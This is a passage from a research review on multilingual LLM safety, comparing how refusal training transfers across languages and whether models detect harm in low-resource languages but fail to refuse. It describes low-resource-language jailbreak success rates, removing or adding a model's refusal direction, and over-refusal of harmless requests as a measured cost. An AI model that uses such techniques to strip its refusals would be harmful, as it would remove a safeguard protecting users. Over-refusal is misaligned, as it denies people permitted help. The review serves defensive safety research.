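| Lithuanian | 3.4% | 5.0% | 26.6% |
| Latvian | 6.2% | 8.1% | 35.0% |

English examples did better than own-language examples in four of these six languages, and in seven of the eleven overall. This is the study's strongest evidence against the view that refusal must be taught separately in each language. Transfer from other languages to English was much weaker. After training on Latvian alone, the model still gave harmful answers to 35.0 per cent of the English questions.

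Related languages often helped each other, but not always more than English did. Training on either Spanish or Portuguese left the other at about 2 per cent. Training on Lithuanian left Latvian, its closest living relative, at 13.8 per cent, more than twice the rate after training on English. The team did not repeat these single-language runs with the 70B model, where they would have been most useful.

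### What these models had learned before

Meta had already safety-trained both models. Removing the refusal direction may leave intact much of what a model learned about which requests are harmful, possibly in several languages. A few thousand English examples may then have restored an existing mechanism instead of building a new one. Shen's team started from a model without safety training, which may be one reason why training on English refusals had no effect in Hausa or Igbo.

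Restoring the old mechanism can't fully explain the 8B model's improvement, because the model became much safer in the low-resource languages than Meta's original. But the same process produced the training and test questions, which gave the trained models an advantage over Meta's.

Over-refusal is a more serious problem. Every pair in RefusEU consists of a harmful question and a preference for refusing it, so a model could do well by refusing everything. The study found that general knowledge barely changed, but it reports no refusal rate for harmless requests. Neuwinger and colleagues later tested a public Llama-3.1-8B model trained on RefusEU with the requests from Deng's study. The attack success rate was 0.0 per cent both in English and on average across Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, three languages absent from RefusEU. Without results for harmless requests in the same languages, we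 can't tell whether refusals learned in European languages transfer extremely well or the model refuses almost anything that looks unusual.

We could infer little about Tajik from even a perfect result in Latvian. Latvian is an official EU language that a 70B model can converse in, while Tajik, Igbo and Yoruba have much less text on the web. If transfer depends on how similarly a model represents a language and English, as it did for toxicity, English-only safety training should do worse in those three languages than it did in Latvian.

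### Training on forty-four languages

Neuwinger's team trained models on MSafeTemp data in 44 languages, including some with much less text than Latvian. They first used supervised fine-tuning on about 208,000 refusals, a similar number of helpful answers to harmless requests, and a much larger set of general instructions. They then used DPO on answers written mostly by the fine-tuned model.

The table shows results for four models that already had safety training. The figures for harmful and harmless requests are averages over the non-English languages in the HarmBench part of the dataset. The mathematics test, GSM8K, consists of school-level word problems in English.

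| Model | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% to 2.0% | 4.5% to 5.3% | 84.0 to 68.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% to 2.9% | 2.7% to 19.8% | 83.0 to 76.2 |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% to 1.4% | 10.3% to 6.3% | 63.3 to 51.4 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% to 1.3% | 23.2% to 6.0% | 80.2 to 72.4 |

Harmful answers became rare in all four models without any increase in size. The gap with English also nearly closed. On the requests based on WildGuardMix, it fell from 12.9 to 0.7 points in Olmo and from 5.5 to about zero in Apertus-8B. Llama had almost no gap on these requests before or after the training.

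Over-refusal varied more. Fine-tuning alone raised it from 2.7 to 28.4 per cent in Olmo and from 4.5 to 14.1 per cent in Llama, and DPO then lowered it again. The preference data encouraged this reduction. Of the 58,272 pairs for Apertus-8B, 53,184 started with a harmless request and preferred a helpful answer to a refusal. The fine-tuned model rarely complied with harmful requests, so it produced few pairs in which a refusal was preferred to a harmful answer.

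The matched harmless requests may understate how much Llama's over-refusal increased. On OR-Bench, an English test of over-refusal, Llama's refusal rate rose from 4.6 to 24.8 per cent. Neuwinger's team consider about a fifth of the prompts in that test harmful, so some of these refusals may be correct.

The loss in mathematics is large, at 15.5 points for Llama, but the safety data may not be the cause. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect the general instructions they mixed in, and their other results mostly support this. When they fine-tuned five pretrained models on the safety data alone, the mathematics score stayed about the same or rose in four and fell by 5 points in the fifth, Apertus-8B.

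### Sixteen languages without any training data

MSafeTemp's evaluation set also covers 16 languages that are not in the training data, including Hausa, Irish, Georgian and Nepali. The next table compares average attack success rates in those languages with the rates in the 43 non-English training languages.

| Model | 43 trained languages | 16 held-out languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% to 2.0% | 16.0% to 2.1% |
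| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% to 2.8% | 15.1% to 3.3% |
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% to 1.1% | 11.0% to 2.3% |

The held-out languages ended at most 1.2 points above the trained ones, which suggests that refusal training transfers across languages. If refusal had to be taught separately in every language, the held-out ones should have barely improved.

Many of the held-out languages have close relatives in the training data, which probably helped. Bosnian is very close to Croatian and Serbian, and Galician to Portuguese. But Georgian and Basque have no close relatives in that data, and they improved about as much as the others in Llama and Apertus. The attack success rate in Basque fell from 29.2 to 1.5 per cent in Llama and from 13.7 to 1.7 per cent in Apertus.

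Hausa better represents languages with little text, and its results were weaker. The rate fell from 8.7 to 3.6 per cent in Llama and from 19.4 to 6.0 per cent in Olmo, but only from 11.1 to 6.9 per cent in Apertus.

Languages included in the training data did not always improve, either. In Amharic, one of these languages, Olmo's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.8 to 23.1 per cent, while the same training reduced Apertus's rate from 31.8 to 1.3 per cent. Perhaps Olmo's Amharic had been too poor to produce many harmful answers and the training improved it enough to do so, but Neuwinger's team did not test comprehension.

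These experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from using many languages. None of the versions compared was safety-trained in English alone, so English refusals may have caused part of the improvement in the held-out languages.

### English data alone in Qwen and Gemma

Miao and colleagues compared their repair with an English-only version. The full repair trains only the pathways that they had linked to refusals in English, using harmful requests and refusals in English together with translations into the other languages. The English-only version trains the same pathways on the English examples alone.

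| Model and test | Before | English only | English and translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 15.2% | 23.4% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 22.8% | 5.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MultiJail | 12.3% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, AdvBench-x | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.2% |

The paper's tables give different starting rates for Qwen on MultiJail, the requests from Deng's study, so it is unclear whether English-only training made the model safer. One table suggests that it made Qwen less safe, but if the starting rate was 28.1 per cent, as another table reports, it helped slightly. Either way, adding translations reduced the rate to about a third of its level after English-only training.

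Training on English alone was nearly enough for Gemma, so it is hard to generalise from Qwen. The Gemma result is hard to generalise too, because the model became much less safe when Zhang and colleagues trained a different set of its neurons on English data. The effect of English-only training seems to depend heavily on the model and on which weights the training changes.

As with RefusEU, the mixture with more languages also had more examples, so translation may have helped partly by adding data. Repeating the English examples or writing more of them would have been a useful control.

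### More languages or more data in each one

How much target-language data a model needs depends on how low the attack success rate has to be. In the 70B Llama model, English examples alone removed most of the harmful answers in six fairly well-resourced languages, and 2,889 examples in each language removed nearly all the rest. MSafeTemp has about 4,700 refusals per language, but languages with no refusals in the data came within 1.2 points of those that had them. None of these experiments varied only the number of examples in a language, so a few hundred might work as well as several thousand.

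Safety training in other languages can replace much of a language's own data. When Miao and colleagues left one language at a time out of Gemma's training data, the average attack success rate on MultiJail in the missing language still fell from 10.1 to 3.9 per cent, although it was still 7.3 per cent in Bengali.

It is less clear whether training data in several languages works better than the same amount in English. In RefusEU, adding five high-resource languages to English reduced the 70B model's rate in the low-resource languages from 9.1 to 5.2 per cent, but the 8B model's rate rose slightly, from 3.3 to 3.9 per cent. The larger model may be better at learning what refusals in different languages have in common. But the mixture also had six times as much data as English alone, and the 8B model's increase is small enough to be chance.

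The training method can matter more than language-specific data or model scale. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on harmful requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, then tested them in those languages and six others. Their method needs no example answers. One copy of the model receives, for example, a Bengali request, its English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. A second copy receives only the Bengali request and learns to match the first copy's probabilities for each token.

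Self-distillation with four training languages reduced the attack success rate against Llama-3-8B on MultiJail from 69.5 to 4.1 per cent in Swahili, which was not one of the four. DPO with the same four languages reduced it only to 53.3 per cent. The two methods differed much less in Javanese, also outside the training data, where the rate fell from 39.4 to 5.1 per cent with self-distillation and to 6.7 per cent with DPO. So DPO can improve safety in a low-resource language it was not trained on, but not reliably.

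The same method worked much less well for Qwen3-8B in Swahili, where the attack success rate fell only from 94.9 to 63.8 per cent. Qin and colleagues count unusable answers as successful attacks, and these made up 57.1 of the remaining 63.8 points. Only 6.7 per cent of the answers were unsafe. The model reasoned safely in English but could not write a usable reply in Swahili, and training on more refusals in other languages would not fix that.

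Together, the experiments suggest that safety data in a range of languages provides most of the protection for any language that a model already writes reasonably well. Safety examples in the language itself then remove a few more points, and probably more in languages such as Hausa, where transfer was weaker. If a model can barely write the language, ordinary text in that language is likely to matter more than either kind of safety data.

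## Do models recognise harm in low-resource languages but fail to refuse?

Whether a language needs more ordinary text or more safety data depends partly on what goes wrong inside the model. When a chatbot gives harmful help in Khmer, the user can't tell from the answer whether the model failed to recognise the request as harmful or recognised the harm and answered anyway.

The remedy depends on whether the model recognises the harm. A model that can't tell harmful Khmer requests from harmless ones has to learn more Khmer, or at least be trained on many Khmer examples of both kinds. If it can already tell them apart, a small adjustment might be enough to make it refuse the harmful ones, without any new text.

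Here, a model "recognises" harm if its activations contain a measurable signal that differs between harmful and harmless requests. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) cites work by Zhao and colleagues, who found separate activation directions for harmfulness and refusal. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply, or represent it as harmless and refuse. The signal can also be present but weak, which makes it hard to distinguish a failure to recognise harm from a failure to refuse.

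### A signal that survives translation

The best-known argument that models recognise harm but fail to refuse comes from Aziz and colleagues. The three models they tested refused 87.9 per cent of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9 per cent in low-resource ones. They used Arditi's method for finding the refusal direction on activations pooled from ten high-resource languages, but they call the result a harmfulness direction. They score a request's harmfulness by the component of its activation along this direction.

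They then checked whether the scores still separated harmful from harmless requests in other languages. Their measure was the AUC (area under the curve), which is easiest to understand as a count of pairs:

AUC = pairs in which the harmful request scores higher ÷ all pairs of one harmful and one harmless request

An AUC of 1 means that every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one, and random scores would give 0.5. The AUC was above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages. Even the lowest values in the six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) were far above chance, although the models often failed to refuse harmful requests in those languages.

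However, harmful requests scored lower in these languages. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 5. In English, four harmful requests score 6, 7, 8 and 9, and four harmless ones score 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the model makes no mistakes. In Khmer, the harmful requests score 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5, and the harmless ones 0, 1, 2 and 3. A harmful request still outscores a harmless one in 15 of the 16 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.94. But the model refuses only one of the four harmful requests, because the other three score below 5. With a threshold of 3.2, it would refuse three of the four and still answer every harmless request.

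The AUC can't reveal this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. A model can therefore have a high AUC and still refuse few harmful requests. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models' main failure is not acting on a signal they already have.

They also tested whether the direction affects behaviour. Removing it in the middle layers reduced refusals in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen2.5-7B and to below 15 per cent in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Adding it restored many refusals in low-resource languages, but a larger amount was needed than in high-resource languages, as we would expect if the scores start lower.

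The same method produces both the "harmfulness direction" and the refusal direction, so the harmfulness score might measure how close a model is to refusing rather than whether it separately recognises harm. In that case, the Khmer requests would be triggering refusal too weakly, which is hard to classify as a failure either to recognise harm or to act on it.

### A new threshold from 32 examples

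If the harm signal is present in a low-resource language but shifted, a few examples in that language should show where the new threshold belongs. Nobody can set a model's own threshold directly, so Aziz and colleagues built a small classifier that uses the model's activations to intervene while the model generates its answer.

The classifier uses ten directions, one from each high-resource language. For a new request, it measures the components along these directions and combines them into one score. Aziz and colleagues trained it on 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests in each high-resource language, then added 32 of each in the target language and chose the threshold. When a request scores above the threshold, the system adds the harmfulness direction to the activation. Otherwise it removes the direction, which makes a mistaken refusal less likely. The amount it adds is

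λ = upper-quartile score of harmful requests − lower-quartile score of harmless requests

with both scores taken from the high-resource languages. The model's weights stay the same.

They measured success by selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. The table gives the averages over the six low-resource languages, in percentage points.

| Model | Unmodified | Classifier without target-language examples | Classifier with 32 of each |
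|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

The new method's average selectivity with the target-language examples was 54.5. Two existing methods that also adjust activations, CAST and AdaSteer, reached 33.6 and 6.8 with the same data. This comparison makes the new method look a little better than it is, because the unmodified models already scored about 34. CAST therefore had no overall benefit, and AdaSteer lowered selectivity and made the models refuse more than half of the harmless requests.

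The improvement is still substantial for so little data. Refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9 to 67.2 per cent, while refusal of harmless ones rose only from 9.9 to 12.7 per cent. But selectivity in the high-resource languages is about 87, so the method closed only about two-fifths of the gap, and a shifted threshold is evidently not the whole problem. The method closed about 60 per cent of the gap in Gemma, 39 per cent in Qwen and 26 per cent in Llama.

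The models seem to have had different reasons for the failures that remained. In Gemma, the classifier had mistaken 94 per cent of the requests that the model still didn't refuse for harmless. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly labelled 68 per cent of them harmful, but the model didn't refuse even after the system added the direction. In Amharic, the most extreme case, the classifier caught 83.6 per cent of the harmful requests, but Qwen still failed to refuse 52.1 per cent of all the harmful requests after the intervention. The study counted only refusals, so some of those replies may have been useless rather than harmful.

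In Yoruba, the unmodified Qwen failed differently, refusing 43.5 per cent of harmful requests but also 39.8 per cent of harmless ones. It could evidently refuse in Yoruba, but its refusals depended little on whether a request was harmful. With the classifier, it refused 87.2 per cent of harmful requests and 48.6 per cent of harmless ones, so the activations contained some information about harm that the model had not been using well.

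The intervention also worked on harmful requests the classifier hadn't seen. On IndoSafety, a set of such requests in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau, refusals rose from 6–16 per cent to 60–89 per cent, depending on the model. But this test doesn't show that the models became more selective, because it used only harmful requests and always adding the direction raised refusals slightly more.

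### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Ivanova tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, in three languages that earlier work on the refusal direction had left out. The table shows compliance rates for harmful requests and, in the last column, silhouette scores for the separation between harmful and harmless requests.

| Language | Unmodified | English direction removed | English direction added | Separation |
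|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 99.8% | – | 0.36 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 1% | 0.17 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 41% | 0.05 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 43% | 0.07 |

At first sight, removing the English direction matters far more in Belarusian, where it raised compliance by 75 points, than in Tajik, where it raised it by 7. But Tajik started at 92 per cent and could rise by only 8 points. Ivanova corrects for this ceiling by dividing the actual rise by the largest possible one:

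corrected effect = (compliance after − compliance before) ÷ (1 − compliance before)

For Tajik, this is (0.991 − 0.920) ÷ (1 − 0.920), or 0.89. It is 0.81 for Bashkir and almost exactly 1 for Belarusian. So the few refusals in Tajik and Bashkir mostly depended on the same direction as refusals in English.

The correction also shows where high compliance was not caused by removing a direction. Compliance in Tajik was 92 per cent both before and after the direction computed from Tajik requests was removed, so the corrected effect is zero. Removing the Bashkir direction lowered compliance in Bashkir from 87.9 to 72.2 per cent, a corrected effect of −1.30. This figure exaggerates a drop of 16 points, because the formula divides it by the 12 points between the original compliance rate and 100 per cent.

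There is no such ceiling when Ivanova adds the English direction, because compliance has room to fall. Adding it nearly eliminated compliance in Belarusian but removed only about half of it in the other two languages. The added direction pushes the model towards refusal whether or not the model has detected any harm. If failed recognition were the only problem in Tajik, adding enough of the direction should have produced refusals there too.

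Ivanova may have used too little of the direction in Tajik. Aziz and colleagues found that low-resource languages need more of it, and Ivanova reports only one strength. A larger amount might also have made the model refuse harmless requests, which Ivanova did not measure in this test.

The separation scores suggest that recognition is weak as well. However, they were measured at layer 30, which suited English. The Bashkir refusal direction was most similar to the English one at about layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at about layers 20 to 25, so scores from a single layer may understate recognition. Translation problems could also have lowered the scores. Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of any of the three languages, checked the machine translations using Russian, Turkish and Persian, and was least confident about Bashkir.

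### When the harmless requests resemble the harmful ones

A model could separate harmful from harmless requests without recognising harm. Aziz and colleagues took their harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. A request for instructions to make a weapon differs from a request for a recipe in topic, wording and length as well as harm, so a high AUC might partly reflect these other differences.

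Ifebi and colleagues avoided this in Minionese by rewriting each of 385 harmful requests as a harmless one with nearly the same structure and length. For example, a request for a letter inciting violence became a request for a letter encouraging peace. They then used plain translations of these pairs to train probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether a request is harmful. They trained a separate probe for each of 18 languages at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B.

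In the top three of their four resource tiers, the probes' AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers on. In Yoruba and Zulu, which are in the lowest tier, it approached 0.5 (chance level) in the late layers of all three models. This seems to contradict Aziz and colleagues, whose scores separated harmful from harmless Yoruba requests well in two of the same models.

The two studies measured different layers, though. Aziz and colleagues used layer 10 in Llama and layer 15 in Qwen, both in the middle of the network or earlier. A signal could be present there and fade before the model starts its answer. The easier harmless requests probably explain some of the difference too.

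Swahili looks more like a case where models recognise harm but fail to refuse. Ifebi and colleagues put it in their third tier, where the probes worked well, yet Qwen failed to refuse 96 per cent of the harmful Swahili requests and Aya 95 per cent. They suggest that the harm signal in such cases points too far from the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. They attributed most of the failures to a combination of a weak harm signal and a weak refusal signal, and a few in the lowest tier to failed recognition alone. They found no case in which the harm signal was adequate but the model suppressed the refusal.

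Balani and Panda tested Aziz's conclusion more directly. They trained a probe only on English requests and applied it to nine other languages, once with harmless requests from Alpaca and once with XSTest, a set in which harmless questions, such as how to kill a computer process, resemble harmful ones. Length alone separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.69 in the first test and 0.53 in the second, so the second test gives the probe fewer superficial cues to rely on.

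| Language | Qwen2.5-7B: unrelated | Qwen2.5-7B: similar | Aya-Expanse-8B: unrelated | Aya-Expanse-8B: similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| French | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Telugu | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

The English probe could tell harmful requests from unrelated harmless ones in every language, as it had for Aziz and colleagues. When the harmless requests resembled the harmful ones, it remained very good in French but was hardly better than guessing in Amharic. Balani and Panda conclude that models recognise harm less well in low-resource languages and that the earlier test missed this because it was too easy.

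Bad translation is the main alternative explanation. Balani and Panda translated the requests back into English and measured how closely the wording matched the original. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about the same, but Qwen's AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and by only 0.04 and 0.02 in the other two. Generally poor translation is therefore unlikely to explain the Telugu drop, but a small error in a key word would be enough. If the translator rendered "kill a process" with a Telugu word for murder, the harmless question would become strange or threatening. Translating it back could still produce "kill", so the error wouldn't lower the score.

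The tokenizer may contribute to the drop in AUC, which tended to be larger in languages that it splits into more pieces. Hindi is an exception, with about as many tokens per English word as Amharic in Qwen (5.3 and 5.2) but a much smaller drop. With only nine languages, the study can't separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of the amount of text.

An English probe will miss part of the signal if a model represents harm in Swahili along a somewhat different direction. Minionese also used closely matched requests, but its probes trained on Swahili had an AUC of at least 0.85, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for the English probes. This comparison is rough because the requests differ between the studies, but it suggests that some of the apparent loss in Swahili comes from this difference in direction.

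### How little of the English signal remains

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger loss in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For the study, native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions from Do-Not-Answer, an English test set, and then wrote versions that express the same harm in terms familiar to local people.

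For each language, the team computed the difference r between the average harmful and harmless activations and compared it with the English one:

retained share = (r_language · r_English) ÷ (r_English · r_English)

In the earlier two-number example, the difference was (4, 3) for English and (1.6, 1.2) for another language. The retained share is (6.4 + 3.6) ÷ 25, or 40 per cent. A share of zero means harmful and harmless requests in the other language have the same average component along the English direction.

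The table gives the shares for translated requests at layer 16.

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than a tenth of the English signal. The localised requests gave similar results. In Qwen, the shares for Swahili and Amharic were below zero, meaning that harmful requests scored slightly lower than harmless ones on average. This is hard to reconcile with the figures of Aziz and colleagues. Both teams used middle layers (16 and 15), so the discrepancy most likely comes from the choice of requests. Many requests in Aziz's collection are blunt commands to do something illegal, which may be easier to detect in a language the model knows poorly.

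Oppong and colleagues argue that the models encode the harmful ideas but don't connect them to refusal. Part of their evidence is that translated and localised requests differ from harmless ones in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996. But the localised requests are rewrites of the translated ones, and the team compared both with the same harmless requests, so shared topics and wording could make the two directions nearly identical even if the models don't recognise harm.

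The examples of models recognising harm but failing to refuse are more persuasive in some languages than in others. Mistral gave a coherent, grammatical answer to one harmful request in Swahili, so it clearly understood the request. In the Twi and Amharic answers, native speakers found weak understanding and repetition, and Qwen's Amharic script was badly corrupted. These problems make it more plausible that the models failed to recognise the harm.

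The team also trained a probe on English requests, but its results don't always match the retained shares. In Mistral, the probe tended to label harmful Swahili requests unsafe even though the retained share was −7.4 per cent. A probe can use any feature that separates harmful from harmless requests, while the retained share measures a single direction, so each could miss differences that the other detects. Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and recommend experiments that change the activations.

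### Shared early, separate later

Of these experiments, the one in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) best fits the idea that models recognise harm but fail to refuse. It used Sarvam-30B, a model for English and the main Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. At layer 11 of 19, the harmfulness directions for Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam were nearly parallel to the English one, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90.

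The change that accompanied a refusal came later in the network and was almost at right angles to this direction. The model is a mixture of experts, and sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. At layer 11, English and the Indian languages shared many of the experts most associated with harmful requests. By the last layer, the overlap fell from 0.43 to 0.03, about the level of chance.

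Kompella and Mahajan then added the harmfulness direction at layer 10 while the model wrote its answer. Among requests in the Indian languages, the model refused 65 per cent of the harmful ones it had previously answered and 4 per cent of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same length produced refusals in only about 13 per cent of the harmful cases. Amplifying the harm signal can therefore cause a refusal, even though refusal itself corresponds to a different direction.

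They conclude that the gap is "not a detection failure", but their measurements leave open the possibility that the model detected harm, but too weakly, in the Indian languages. The vector separating harmful from harmless requests had a length of 37.4 in English and only 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, and strengthening it restored most of the missing refusals. Sarvam's developers also built it for these languages, so its results are a poor guide to how Llama handles Twi.

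The feature study *When Safety Speaks a Language* found a similar change across layers in smaller models. It used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break an activation down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. In each language and layer, *When Safety Speaks a Language* picked out the five features that best predicted a harmful answer and the five that best predicted a harmless one. It then compared these sets between languages:

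overlap = features in both sets ÷ features in at least one set

In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, languages shared the most safety features in the middle layers. For the features that predict harmless answers, German and Chinese had an average overlap of 0.43 in Gemma's middle layers, the same as two languages that have five features each and share three (3 ÷ 7). In both models, the safety features predicted the answer best in later layers, where languages shared fewer of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, languages shared the most features in the late layers. English shared few features with the other languages in the late layers of all three models.

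This pattern could explain why Gemma and Llama represent harm similarly across languages but respond to it differently. However, the features predict what the model will answer, which is not the same as whether it has recognised harm. The study also covers only eight widely spoken languages (English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi), so it offers no direct evidence about Yoruba or Tajik.

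Repairs may change the language a model answers in. When the study replaced Vietnamese features with Chinese ones in Qwen, harmful answers fell by 4 points, but the model largely stopped answering in Vietnamese. The same kind of change had almost no effect on the language of Llama's answers. In Qwen, the safety features were apparently too closely linked to the language features to change separately.

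### A signal the model may not use

Even a perfect probe can't establish that a model recognises harm in a way that affects whether it refuses. The probe is a separate classifier and may rely on information that the model doesn't use. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments in which removing information that a probe could easily read did not necessarily make the model much worse at its original task. Such information may be left over from earlier processing and never used again (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

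*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the features that a probe relied on with those that most affected the model's output. Disabling features that were in both groups changed the output much more than disabling the same number of features that only the probe used. A probe for harm in Amharic could likewise rely on words about weapons or theft that do not affect whether the model refuses.

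A model can also understand much more about a request than its refusals depend on. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that OLMo-3-7B learned to represent right and wrong during pretraining, while most of its refusal mechanism formed later. Removing the refusal direction ended refusals but hardly changed the model's moral judgements. Its refusals depended on a narrow signal of harm rather than the wider moral content. Llama's refusals drew on more of that content, so the result isn't general. Reblitz-Richardson did not compare languages, but a model could learn from Swahili text what counts as harmful, later learn to refuse from mostly English examples, and so fail to refuse some Swahili requests it recognises as harmful.

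Experiments that change activations are better evidence than probes alone, but they also need careful interpretation. Aziz and colleagues used their classifier to decide which requests were harmful, then added their direction to those requests. The higher selectivity shows that a developer can use the signal in Khmer or Sinhala, but not that the unmodified model was using it.

### Why the studies disagree

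Much of the disagreement comes from what each study asked its classifier to do. The table compares the three that report an AUC.

| Study | Harmless requests | Languages used for training | AUC in low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | Unrelated | Ten high-resource languages | Mostly above 0.85 |
| Balani and Panda, easy test | Unrelated | English | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| Balani and Panda, hard test | Similar wording | English | 0.55 to 0.80 |
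| Ifebi and colleagues | Matched pairs | The language tested | Near 0.5 for Yoruba and Zulu in late layers |

Even in low-resource languages, models seem to detect that a request is about weapons or fraud, but they are much worse at detecting whether it is actually harmful. Aziz and colleagues used topic detection effectively to block blatantly harmful requests. But they measured over-refusal only on ordinary harmless requests, so the rate for harmless questions that sound dangerous is probably higher than the 12.7 per cent they report.

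The amount of text in a language explains some of the remaining differences. In Belarusian, the harm signal is fairly clear, and adding the English direction is enough to make Qwen2.5-14B refuse. Swahili falls in between, as probes can find the signal but it often doesn't produce a refusal. Models seem to recognise harm poorly in Yoruba, Zulu and Bashkir, at least in the layers these studies examined, so a new threshold alone is unlikely to be enough.

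However, the same language can fall into different groups in different models. In Amharic, Gemma-2-9B refused 72.7 per cent of harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B 9.8 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B 4.4 per cent. All three have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so size can't account for the difference. None of these studies compared a small and a large model from the same family, so they don't show whether scale strengthens the harm signal, its link to refusal, or both.

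Aziz and colleagues recommend that developers test whether a model represents harm in a language before choosing a repair. Qwen would pass that test in Amharic with an AUC of 0.98 if the harmless examples were everyday instructions, but would score 0.56 if they were questions that resemble harmful ones. From the lower score, the developer would know that resetting the threshold could not fix the problem.
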